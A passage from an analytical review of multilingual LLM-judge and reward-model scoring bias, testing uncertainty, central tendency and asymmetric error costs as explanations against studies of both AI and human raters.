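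NLL is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. If an evaluator is unsure about Hebrew in ways that NLL misses, the effect of that uncertainty will show up in the Hebrew baseline and look like a separate effect of language.

Each response exists in 23 versions, so a more direct test would be a regression with a baseline for each response. This would compare each response only with its own translations and show whether the versions with higher NLL got higher scores. Zhou and colleagues include the content of the response in their general formula for a score but not in these regressions, so differences in the length and content of the responses affect the estimates for NLL.

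### Scores and uncertainty within one language

If doubt about a particular response raised its score, responses with higher NLL should also score higher within a single language. Zhou and colleagues fitted a regression for each language, model and task, which gives 92 slopes per task. The table shows how many were significantly positive or negative.

| Task | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
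|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4 | 23 | 65 |
| Chat-Hard | 23 | 42 | 27 |
| Safety | 43 | 1 | 48 |
| Reasoning | 73 | 0 | 19 |

The significant slopes were mostly negative for chat and almost all positive for reasoning and safety. The sign also varied by model. In every language, BTRM-Qwen's slope on Chat-Hard was positive and URM's was negative.

Languages with a higher average NLL can also have higher average scores, even if answers with a higher NLL score lower within each language. The invented data below give the NLL and score of three answers, each translated into three languages.

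| Answer | Language A: NLL | Score | Language B: NLL | Score | Language C: NLL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 3.0 | 300 | 3.8 | 500 | 4.6 |
| Medium | 200 | 2.5 | 400 | 3.3 | 600 | 4.1 |
| Long | 300 | 2.0 | 500 | 2.8 | 700 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 200 | 2.5 | 400 | 3.3 | 600 | 4.1 |

Within each language, the score drops by half a point for every extra 100 units of NLL, a perfect negative correlation. Across the languages, though, average score rises in exact proportion to average NLL. Pooling all nine scores gives a correlation of +0.52, close to the +0.50 that Zhou and colleagues found for individual responses. A pooled correlation of that size therefore doesn't show that an evaluator favours the responses it finds improbable.

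Reversals like this occur in the real data, in both directions. On Chat-Hard, URM's correlation across languages was +0.50, but its slope was negative within each of the 23 languages. On reasoning, Skywork-Gemma's correlation across languages was −0.66, but its slope was positive within every language.

The negative slopes count against the broad claim that evaluators score any response more generously when it is less familiar, and they mean a developer can't use a high NLL to find the English answers that a reward model has overrated. They don't rule out a language-wide effect, in which an evaluator scores everything written in Greek more leniently. Even the positive slopes may have little to do with uncertainty. Summed NLL rises with length, so these slopes could mean only that reward models give higher scores to longer solutions to reasoning problems.

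### Do the measures capture uncertainty?

Length also complicates the comparison between languages. Zhou and colleagues report summed and per-token NLL for URM's underlying language model:

| Language | Summed NLL | Per-token NLL | Implied number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 |
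| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

The last column divides the first figure by the second. Hebrew has 2.6 times the summed NLL of English and 2.6 times as many tokens, so nearly all of the difference comes from the token count. Zhou and colleagues defend the summed figure, arguing that the same content is less predictable to the model in Hebrew and is also split into more tokens, so dividing by the token count hides the difference in predictability. Summed NLL does in principle give the probability of the whole text, but with these numbers it is almost impossible to separate predictability from token count.

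The per-token figures are also implausibly high. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and guessing among them at random would give an average NLL of 11.8 per token. A figure of 33 is far worse, which suggests a calculation error or a model that wasn't working as a language model. If NLL per token is about the same regardless of the text, summed NLL mostly measures the number of tokens. Skywork-LLaMA's totals are nearly identical to URM's, so they probably have the same problem. Skywork-Gemma's totals are much lower, from 559 to 954, but its correlation across languages was still +0.51, so the link doesn't depend entirely on the suspect figures.

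Head disagreement has a different flaw, because it may rise automatically with the score. In a simplified version with three heads, a bad, brief answer gets 1 for helpfulness, 1 for coherence and 1 for verbosity, so the spread is zero. A good, brief answer gets 4, 4 and 1, so the spread is 1.4. The second answer has a higher score and more "disagreement", but nothing in the example involves uncertainty. The correlation between score and disagreement across individual responses is +0.92, which is so high that the two probably rise together for a similar reason.

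Semantic entropy is the most convincing of the measures because it depends on how much the verdicts vary, not on the length of the response. It correlated with scores at +0.65 and +0.68 across languages, but only at +0.19 and +0.24 across individual responses. Differences in answer quality could explain part of the weaker correlation. A judge may give a very poor answer a 1 every time but give a slightly better one sometimes a 2 and sometimes a 3, so better answers would have both higher scores and higher entropy.

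These correlations cannot establish that uncertainty causes the higher scores, because the amount of training text, script, number of tokens, translation quality and similarity to English all vary together. To separate them, researchers could train one evaluator further on Greek and see whether its Greek scores fell as it became more certain.

Zhou and colleagues also translated the instructions for their LLM judges, so some of the shift in those judges' scores could come from the prompt. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, measured the effect of changing only the instructions from English to the language of the text. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, and Aya Expanse 32B's fell by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's fell by 2.16. The reward models received no instructions, so translated instructions can't explain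 the shift in their scores.

### Studies that found no link, or the opposite one

Several studies comparing familiar and unfamiliar text within one language mostly find that judges prefer the familiar text. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated probable sentences and underrated improbable ones. This is stronger evidence about leniency than a correlation with raw scores, because it measures the gap between the judge's score and a human one. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports a similar preference for text with low perplexity, whether or not the judge had written it. But familiarity doesn't explain all of a judge's preference for its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that preference remained on coding questions even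 among the texts with the lowest perplexity.

A judge may also be right to mark down uncertain work. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares solutions to the same maths problem by their average entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A Qwen3-30B judge tended to give higher scores to lower-entropy solutions, possibly because they were better, with correlations of 0.44 on sums and 0.56 on word problems. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B also slightly favoured low-entropy solutions to the sums (0.16), but it slightly favoured high-entropy solutions to the word problems (−0.20).

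These results need not conflict with a shift between languages, because the within-language slopes for chat in Zhou and colleagues' data were mostly negative too. Other studies disagree with Zhou and colleagues about how scores differ between languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between an English answer and one in another language. Most favoured English when the question was in English. M-Prometheus 14B, which was also a judge in the 23-language study, showed less preference for an answer as its perplexity rose relative to the other answer, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. However, perplexity didn't fully explain the preference for English. The paper also cites four earlier studies in which judges gave lower pointwise scores to text in lower-resource languages.

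Mehrabi and colleagues found almost no overall difference between scores for English and for low-resource languages. They tested four judges with nine kinds of prompt in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. Two of the judges, Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were also in the 23-language study. Depending on the prompt, the average score for English was between 0.13 points lower and 0.21 points higher than for the low-resource languages. When the instructions were in the language of the text, as in the 23-language study, the English average was 0.01 points higher.

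The results behind that average vary widely between tasks. In maths, English scored from 0.79 points lower to 0.54 points higher, although there were only eight problems per language. The study also had little chance of detecting leniency on some tasks, because most of the texts were correct, human-written references. Question answering and reference translations averaged above 4.5 out of 5, so a lenient judge could hardly have scored them higher.

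The studies may disagree because they scored texts of different quality. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) scored good and bad versions of the same reading test in 122 languages. The good versions were human translations, and the bad ones mixed passages, questions and answers from different tests. The evaluators in the benchmark included URM and Skywork-LLaMA. Evaluators tended to score bad versions higher and good versions lower in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Such an evaluator would look lenient in Zhou and colleagues' study, which scored only the worse responses, but not in Mehrabi and colleagues' study, which scored mostly good ones.

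## Central tendency as an explanation

Central tendency can look like leniency when only weak answers are scored. Zhou and colleagues based their main results on the worse response to each prompt, so central tendency that grew with uncertainty could in principle produce those results without leniency.

### Why an uncertain rater should score towards the middle

Suppose a rater has some expectation about quality before reading an answer, and reading it gives only an imprecise impression. Let $\mu$ be the expected quality, and let true quality $q$ vary around it with variance $\sigma^2$. The impression $x$ equals $q$ plus random noise with variance $\tau^2$. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the most probable quality is the value of $q$ that minimises

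$$\frac{(q-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{(x-q)^2}{\tau^2}$$

This sum grows as $q$ moves away from the expectation or from the impression. Setting its derivative to zero gives the rater's best estimate:

$$\hat q = w\,x+(1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of impression and expectation, and a noisier impression gets less weight. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The table shows its effect for a rater who expects a quality of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.

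| Standard deviation of noise | Weight on impression | Average score, answer worth 2 | Average score, answer worth 4.5 | Spread of scores over many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 4.30 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 3.04 | 3.81 | 0.55 |

As the noise rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the weak answer's score rises by 0.74 points and the strong answer's falls by 0.49. A study would therefore find leniency under uncertainty if it scored only weak answers, and severity if it scored only strong ones.

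The last column is the standard deviation of the rater's scores, $\sigma\sqrt{w}$. Scores bunch together as noise grows, even though the quality of the answers varies as much as before.

Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average. With a noise of 1.5, shrinking raw impressions would reduce a rater's typical error from 1.5 points to 0.83. But unusually good answers score too low and unusually bad ones score too high, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the judge to catch the bad ones.

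### Central tendency in human raters

Managers show central tendency when they rate employees. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compiled five-point rating distributions from several published studies of firms. Managers hardly ever used the two lowest ratings, and the most common rating was the middle one or the one above it. These distributions don't prove bias, because nobody knows how well the employees worked. A firm that hires carefully and dismisses poor performers may have few people who deserve a 1.

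Rilke and Sliwka also used data from an experiment in which true performance was known. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. A human supervisor saw a worker's result on one random page and estimated the percentage correct over all ten. Supervisors also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right, with a standard deviation of 15.5. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information and fitted a line to each set of ratings:

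$$\text{human rating} = 18.3+0.573\times\text{page result}$$

$$\text{GPT-5-mini rating} = 20.2+0.525\times\text{page result}$$

Both lines match the shrinkage formula closely. GPT-5-mini's weight on the page result is 0.525, which leaves 0.475 for the average of 42.5 and gives an intercept of 20.2. For the human supervisors, the intercept is 18.1. A worker who got 80% of the page right therefore received about 62 from GPT-5-mini and 64 from the average human.

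The size of the weight is also reasonable. Chance alone would make a result on ten images vary by about 16 points around the worker's true level, and the formula gives a weight of 0.50 for that much noise. The human supervisors followed the line only on average. The page result explained 27% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 99% for GPT-5-mini's.

When the rating determined the worker's bonus, human supervisors added almost ten points whatever the page result, and GPT-5-mini added none. On a plot of ratings against page results, leniency therefore raises the line, while shrinkage flattens it. But every supervisor saw only one page, so the experiment can't show whether the line gets flatter as the evidence gets worse.

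### Central tendency in AI evaluators

Clinicians screen for cognitive impairment by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. They score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score 597 drawings by older Americans. They chose about 100 drawings for each human score, so extreme scores were about as common as middle ones.

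GPT-5's scores were the closest to the human scores, with 92% within one point. But of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1, and of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4. Gemini and Claude bunched their scores toward the middle of the scale even more.

Some central tendency is unavoidable, because a rater who misscores an item at either end of the scale can only err towards the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on clock drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%, so the limits of the scale don't fully explain GPT-5's central tendency.

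Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but tends not to give extreme scores. The scores at the bottom of the scale fit this. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but gave a 0 only to the clearest cases. At the top of the scale, however, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4, which suggests that it could hardly distinguish them. Bunching there could come from a noisy impression, as in the shrinkage formula.

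Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score helped mainly with the 5s. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on 5s and from 35% to 41% on 0s. Zhang and colleagues also removed medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, but GPT-5 then scored only 5% of the 5s correctly. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand. None of these tests measured how unsure the model was about each drawing.

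In essay marking, the evidence for central tendency is less consistent. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Across all the essays, the judges scored 88 points too low on average. If 88 points were added to every score to correct for this, the weakest essays would still be scored 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low.

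These figures overstate the compression because the human marks are noisy too. An essay can land in the weakest fifth partly because its marker was unusually harsh, so even a perfect judge would score that group higher than the markers did. This is regression to the mean, and the shrinkage formula gives its size. If half the variance in human marks were noise, essays marked 300 points below average would, on average, deserve a mark only 150 points below it.

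Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays, each of which two trained raters had marked. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rater's mark and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's, whose errors had no influence on the grouping. On two of the four essay sets, all eleven judges still compressed their scores. On a third there was no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge spread weak and strong essays further apart. Judges' central tendency therefore seems to depend on the task.

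### What the 23-language study shows

Zhou and colleagues scored the worse responses because scores for those responses vary more. Better responses tend to score near the top of the scale, where a shift between languages would be hard to see. This is a sensible reason, but it leaves out the better responses, for which leniency would raise scores and central tendency would lower them.

The spread of the scores still offers some evidence. A judge that added the same amount to everything in Hindi would raise the average and leave the spread unchanged, while shrinkage would narrow it. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average, the standard deviation of the rewards was:

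- English: 5.92
- German and Portuguese: 5.44
- 17 other languages: 4.88 to 5.39
- Hindi and Turkish: 4.70
- Persian: 4.69

English has the widest spread, as shrinkage predicts for the language that reward models handle best. Since the spread is proportional to $\sqrt{w}$, the gap between English and Persian would mean that the impression gets 37% less weight in Persian. Raising the noise from 0.5 to 1 in the worked example causes about the same drop. The match is imperfect, because Hebrew had the highest NLL for two of the four reward models and Greek for another, but neither language is among the three with the narrowest spread.

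Bradley–Terry training should also lead a reward model to give two Persian answers closer rewards when it is less certain which is better. This compression doesn't depend on any expectation about quality, and it can explain a narrower spread of scores but not a higher average.

The averages fit central tendency less well. If LLM judges pulled uncertain scores towards the midpoint of 3, averages below 3 in English would rise in other languages and averages above 3 would fall. Qwen 2.5 72B's average on safety rises towards the midpoint, from 2.26 in English to 2.72 in Hindi, but Aya Expanse 32B's average on chat moves away from it, from 4.42 to 4.64.

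Aya's result is more typical. The Hindi average is closer to 3 than the English average in only three of the 16 combinations of judge and task, all on safety. The pattern extends to other languages on chat, where the four judges' combined average was 3.72 in English and higher in 17 of the other 22 languages.

The next table compares English with Hindi by task. The rewards are standardised so that 0 is roughly the average over all languages and tasks.

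| Task | Reward models: English | Hindi | Change | LLM judges: English | Hindi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2.15 | −1.02 | +1.13 | 2.59 | 2.91 | +0.32 |
| Chat-Hard | −0.82 | +0.48 | +1.30 | 3.33 | 4.08 | +0.75 |
| Reasoning | +0.36 | +0.55 | +0.19 | 3.37 | 3.70 | +0.33 |
| Chat | +0.46 | +0.86 | +0.40 | 3.72 | 4.14 | +0.42 |

Shrinkage towards 0 would raise the rewards for safety and Chat-Hard, which started below 0, and lower those for reasoning and chat. All four rose, but safety and Chat-Hard rose far more. The reward models therefore seem to combine compression with a general upward shift. The LLM judges' scores also shifted upward but show no clear sign of compression, since safety had the lowest scores in English and rose no more than reasoning did.

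### Which score is the centre?

Central tendency could still explain more of the result if judges pull scores towards their own usual score rather than towards the midpoint. Judges do have usual scores. Li and colleagues found one judge that favoured a 4 on a 5-point scale, and changing the order or labels of the rubric mostly left the judges' overall score distributions unchanged.

The usual score also depends on what the judge is rating. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of 500 large American companies, it gave about 60% of them the midpoint, "meets expectations". When they then told it to give a 1 to the worst fifth, it gave a 1 to only 0.2%.

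Its ratings of job applications were lenient in a different way. Rilke and Sliwka had one copy of GPT-5-mini write applications at five levels of quality and another copy rate them. The worst applications mostly got a 2 or a 3, while the ratings of the best were roughly right. The fitted line was

$$\text{rating} = 1.54+0.73\times\text{quality}$$

On this line, rating and quality are equal at 5.6, which is above the top of the scale. If this is shrinkage, its centre is so high that it raises every application and lowers none. (The bad applications may also have been better than intended, since a language model wrote them.)

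Aya's chat scores raise the same difficulty. A pull towards a usual score could lift its average from 4.42 to 4.64 only if the usual score were higher than 4.64. That is possible if Aya gives most answers a 5, but a pull towards a 5 has almost the same effect as leniency. If the usual score can differ for every judge and task, central tendency can fit nearly any set of averages, so the averages can no longer be used to test it.

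Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators expect less of text in an unfamiliar language and therefore score it more generously. But in the shrinkage formula, a lower expectation $\mu$ lowers the estimate. Their explanation works only if evaluators score a response by how far it exceeds expectations, as a teacher might praise a beginner's essay for being better than most beginners' work. The correlations between uncertainty and score are not enough to determine whether evaluators do this.

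A judge might also favour a particular number regardless of what it stands for. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested for this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converting the scores back. If a judge tends to rate work as good, its converted scores will match those it gave on the original scale. If it favours the number 4, its 4s on the reversed scale convert to 2s, and a judge that looked lenient now looks severe. A preference for 3 would look the same on both scales, because 3 is the middle of each.

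Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and compared the effect of reversing the scale with the effect of asking again on the same scale. Reversal caused more disagreement in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations. On a benchmark of summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time when asked again but only 65% of the time on the reversed scale. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4, at 86% and 82%. The numbers on the scale therefore influence scores, but these agreement rates don't show whether the numbers raise or lower them.

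For six of the seven judges, reversal mattered least when they scored whether a summary was faithful to its source, which a judge can check against the text. It mattered more for coherence and relevance. This could mean that judges rely more on habit when they have less evidence, as they would under central tendency. However, GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, and Kim and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

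### What happens to good answers

Scoring good and bad answers under both low and high uncertainty, without changing their content, distinguishes leniency from central tendency. As uncertainty increases, leniency raises the scores of both, whereas central tendency raises the scores of bad answers and lowers those of good ones, as long as the good ones score above the centre.

Son and colleagues came close to running this test when they used reading tests in 122 languages, although the amount of web text in a language is only a proxy for uncertainty. They found that bad versions got higher scores and good versions got lower scores in low-resource languages. They contrast this with an earlier study that reported higher scores for low-resource languages in general.

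They also measured how well each evaluator separated good from bad. For each language, they divided the gap between the two average scores by the evaluator's widest gap in any language. The mean of these ratios, which would be 1 if the gap were the same in every language, was 0.85 for GPT-4, 0.59 for the open judge Prometheus 2 and 0.56 for Skywork-LLaMA. These figures somewhat overstate the compression, because a single language with an unusually wide gap lowers the ratio for all the others. Skywork-LLaMA's scores also varied the most with language of any reward model in Zhou and colleagues' study, so at least part of its apparent leniency there may be compression.

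Lower scores for good answers rule out simple leniency, but they don't show that the judge is defaulting to an expected score. Son and colleagues found that Prometheus 2's written feedback often invented flaws in good responses and strengths in bad ones. Such errors make individual scores more scattered while moving the average scores for both good and bad responses towards the middle.

Judges that accept or reject answers show the same effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would accept 42% of the answers from a model that is right 20% of the time, and 87% from a model that is right 95% of the time. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%, even though it has no expectation about the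 model.

Scoring the same answer repeatedly could separate the two causes. A judge that falls back on its expectation should give an unclear answer a similar middling score each time, while one that invents flaws and strengths may give it a 2 on one attempt and a 5 on the next. The narrower spread of rewards in Persian, Turkish and Hindi looks more like the first behaviour, but it comes from reward models, which don't write feedback and so can't invent flaws or strengths in it.

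Other evidence on good answers is inconclusive. Mehrabi and colleagues scored mostly good texts, so central tendency should have lowered the scores in low-resource languages, but on average those scores hardly differed from the English ones. Zhou and colleagues report language averages only for the worse responses, though they must have scored the better ones too, since they calculated pairwise accuracy. Averages for the better responses would show whether their evaluators are lenient in less familiar languages or only less able to tell good answers from bad.

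## Unequal costs of error as an explanation

Central tendency does not explain the whole pattern, because the reward models' average scores rose from English to Hindi even on tasks where they started above the centre. This rise could occur if a rater treats some errors as worse than others. For example, a manager who would rather overrate an employee than underrate one has a reason to round up when in doubt, and to round up further as doubt increases.

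### A rater who would rather score too high

Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, built a mathematical model of such a manager. The manager wants every rating $r$ to match the employee's true quality $q$, and would rate everyone accurately if $q$ were known. But errors in the two directions have different costs:

$$\text{cost}=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(q-r) & \text{if } r<q\\ r-q & \text{if } r\ge q\end{cases}$$

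If $\lambda$ is 6, a rating that is one point too low is as bad as one that is six points too high.

In practice the manager knows only how likely each value of $q$ is. Raising the rating slightly adds to the cost if the rating is already too high, and saves $\lambda$ times as much if it is still too low. The manager should therefore keep raising it until the two balance:

$$P(q<r)=\lambda\,P(q>r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(q<r)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

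The best rating is the $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ quantile of the manager's belief about the employee. This is the median when $\lambda$ is 1, but when $\lambda$ is 6, the best rating has a six-in-seven chance of being too high.

If quality and noise follow normal distributions, the rating has an exact formula. In the symbols of the shrinkage formula, with $\mu$ for expected quality, $\sigma$ for the spread of true quality, $x$ for the manager's impression, $\tau$ for the noise in it and $w$ for the weight it deserves,

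$$r=\mu+w(x-\mu)+z_\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

The first two terms make up the shrinkage estimate, which is the rating an average employee deserves plus a discounted adjustment for what the manager saw. The last term is the inflation. Its square root measures the manager's remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation, and $z_\lambda$ converts the cost ratio $\lambda$ into a number of standard deviations. $z_\lambda$ is 0 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.43 when $\lambda$ is 2, and 1.07 when $\lambda$ is 6.

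In Golman and Bhatia's example, a manager called Alice has employees with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. Her impressions have a noise of 6, and her $\lambda$ is 6. Barry's work looks like a 60 and Bob's like a 40. Alice gives her impressions a weight of 0.64, so her best estimates are 56.4 and 43.6. Her remaining uncertainty is 4.8 points, and she inflates each rating by 1.07 times that amount, or 5.1 points. Barry therefore gets 61.5, which is higher than the 60 his work appeared to deserve, and Bob gets 48.7.

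The table shows what would happen to Alice's ratings if the noise doubled.

| Noise | Weight on impression | Remaining uncertainty | Inflation | Average rating, worth 40 | Average rating, worth 50 | Average rating, worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 61.5 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

The weakest employees gain the most because shrinkage and inflation both raise their ratings. For strong employees, shrinkage lowers ratings while inflation raises them. With a noise of 12, an employee who should be rated 40 is rated 14 points too high, while one who should be rated 60 gets almost exactly the right rating.

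Doubling the noise raises the rating of anyone worth less than about 56 and lowers everyone else's. Unlike simple leniency, unequal costs can therefore raise the average score under uncertainty while lowering the scores of good work. Son and colleagues found that good work scored lower in low-resource languages.

The inflation occurs only when the manager is uncertain and the costs of error are unequal. If the manager knows the employee's quality, the square root is zero. If $\lambda$ is 1, $z_\lambda$ is zero and only shrinkage remains. The inflation also has a ceiling, about 8.5 points for Alice, because a manager who learns nothing from an impression still knows how quality varies among employees.

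A $\lambda$ below 1 reverses the prediction. A manager who has to pay for undeserved bonuses may mind overrating more than underrating, and would score lower when uncertain. With a $\lambda$ of one sixth, Alice would take off 5.1 points at a noise of 6 and 7.1 at a noise of 12, and her best employees would lose the most.

Golman and Bhatia also describe an exception. Suppose 90% of answers are worth 2 points, the rest are worth 9, and a rater with a $\lambda$ of 6 can't tell them apart. The six-sevenths quantile is 2, so the rater gives every answer a 2, although the average answer is worth 2.7. Golman and Bhatia dismiss such two-peaked distributions as unrealistic for employees. The distributions are more plausible for answers to factual questions, many of which are simply right or wrong.

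The same reasoning applies to a rater who can only accept or reject. If wrongly rejecting good work is $\lambda$ times as bad as wrongly accepting bad work, the rater should accept work when the probability that it is good is above $1/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 6, this threshold is 14%. Benjamin Franklin's maxim that a hundred guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 99%.

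### Do people inflate more when they know less?

Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers were more lenient, and bunched their ratings more, when information about employees was hard to gather or when they had close relationships with employees. This fits the model if managers are more uncertain when information is hard to gather, and if a close relationship means a higher $\lambda$. This evidence is indirect because jobs that are hard to observe may differ from other jobs in ways that also affect ratings.

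*The psychology of moderate prediction* (Ganzach and Krantz, 1991) studied predictions rather than ratings. According to Mans's doctoral thesis on trust in online markets, it found that people made more generous predictions when they were less certain, for example when predicting students' final grades from test scores. A generous prediction does not obviously help the student, so this kind of leniency may not require sympathy.

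Bolton, Kusterer and Mans (2019), in *Inflated Reputations*, manipulated uncertainty in a laboratory market. Mans's thesis contains an earlier version of the study, with 120 participants. In each round, a seller announced a product's quality and secretly chose what quality to ship. Two buyers bid for the product. The winner saw the quality that arrived and could pay a small fee to rate the seller from 1 to 5. In one condition, buyers always received what the seller had shipped. In the other, a random amount raised or lowered the quality in half of the sales, and neither side knew which. The distortion averaged zero, so it gave buyers no reason to expect worse products.

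| Quality received | Average rating, no distortion | Average rating, distortion | No rating left, no distortion | No rating left, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than announced | 4.37 | 4.40 | 14% | 51% |
| As announced | 4.58 | 4.47 | 39% | 41% |
| Up to 20% less | 2.47 | 3.02 | 31% | 51% |
| Over 20% less | 1.14 | 1.23 | 9% | 24% |
| All sales | 3.67 | 2.93 | 32% | 43% |

Buyers were more lenient only about small shortfalls, where either the seller or bad luck could have been to blame. The difference persisted after Mans and colleagues controlled for the size of the shortfall. Large shortfalls were almost certainly the seller's fault, and buyers rated them about equally badly in both markets. The average over all sales was lower under uncertainty, because sellers took advantage of the doubt and shipped worse products. Researchers who compared only the two averages would have concluded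 that uncertainty makes raters harsher.

More buyers also stayed silent about small shortfalls when there was distortion. If the angriest buyers stayed silent, the remaining ratings would make buyers look more lenient than they were. An earlier experiment by Rice (2012), as Mans describes it, avoided this problem by making feedback compulsory, and it also found fewer poor ratings under uncertainty. But in Rice's experiment chance could only make the outcome worse, so raters may simply have expected less.

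The buyers also knew exactly what quality had arrived and were unsure only about whom to blame. An AI evaluator scoring an answer in Greek doesn't have to assign blame, because the answer is equally bad whoever is responsible.

*Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023) tests the model most directly. It reports the typing experiment whose human ratings Rilke and Sliwka later compared with GPT-5-mini's. Each of 780 supervisors rated one worker's performance over ten pages after seeing the results for either one page or four. The experiment also varied whether the rating determined the worker's bonus and whether supervisors earned more for accurate ratings.

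| Worker's bonus depends on rating | Accuracy pay for supervisor | Pages seen | Average performance | Average rating | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 | +0.7 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | +0.2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 | +8.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 | +4.2 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 | +7.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 | +3.3 |

Supervisors who saw one page and had no bonus to give were hardly lenient, even though they had a lot to be uncertain about. The bonus raised the average rating by 8.3 points. After controlling for the page result, Kusterer and Sliwka found that paying supervisors for accurate ratings removed about two-thirds of the bonus's effect.

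Seeing one page instead of four, by contrast, raised the average rating by only about 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The slope did change, with ratings following the evidence more closely when raters saw four pages, as shrinkage predicts. Kusterer and Sliwka mention earlier studies using written scenarios that had a similar outcome. Less precise information made ratings bunch together but had no consistent effect on leniency.

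This null result doesn't support the idea that uncertainty increases leniency, but it also can't exclude an effect as large as Golman and Bhatia's model predicts. The noise in a supervisor's evidence was about 16 points with one page and perhaps 6 to 8 points with four. By their formula, that difference should cut leniency by a third to a half, which is 3 to 4 points without accuracy pay and 1.5 to 2 points with it. But ratings varied so much between supervisors that chance alone could shift the measured effect by about 4 points in either direction.

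### Why leniency need not grow with uncertainty

Kusterer and Sliwka based their predictions on a different model, in which leniency does not depend on uncertainty at all. The supervisor gains something from every extra point the worker gets, and dislikes errors in proportion to their square, whichever direction they go in. If $s$ is how much the supervisor cares about the worker, $b$ is the worker's benefit per point and $a$ is the importance of accuracy, the best rating is

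$$r=\text{best estimate}+\frac{s\,b}{a}$$

The bonus raises $b$, and accuracy pay raises $a$, so this model also predicts both of the large effects in the experiment. But the added amount is the same after one page as after four. Whether a kind rater becomes more lenient under uncertainty therefore depends on the exact shape of the costs, and evidence that raters are kind isn't enough to tell us.

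Even the link between kindness and leniency is uncertain. Kusterer and Sliwka measured how much supervisors cared about workers by having them divide money between themselves and a worker. When the rating determined a bonus, the more generous supervisors were not clearly more lenient, but they seem to have tried harder. *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that generous supervisors spent an average of 110 seconds on a rating, compared with 86 for the others, and made smaller errors.

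Managers can also be lenient under uncertainty for reasons other than wanting to spare workers. *The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees* (Kamphorst and Swank, 2012) models managers who care only about output. Some of them can't tell how good a worker is, but they still have reasons to give praise, because workers who believe in their own ability work harder. A wrong appraisal damages the manager's credibility, which limits the praise when the worker seems to be doing badly.

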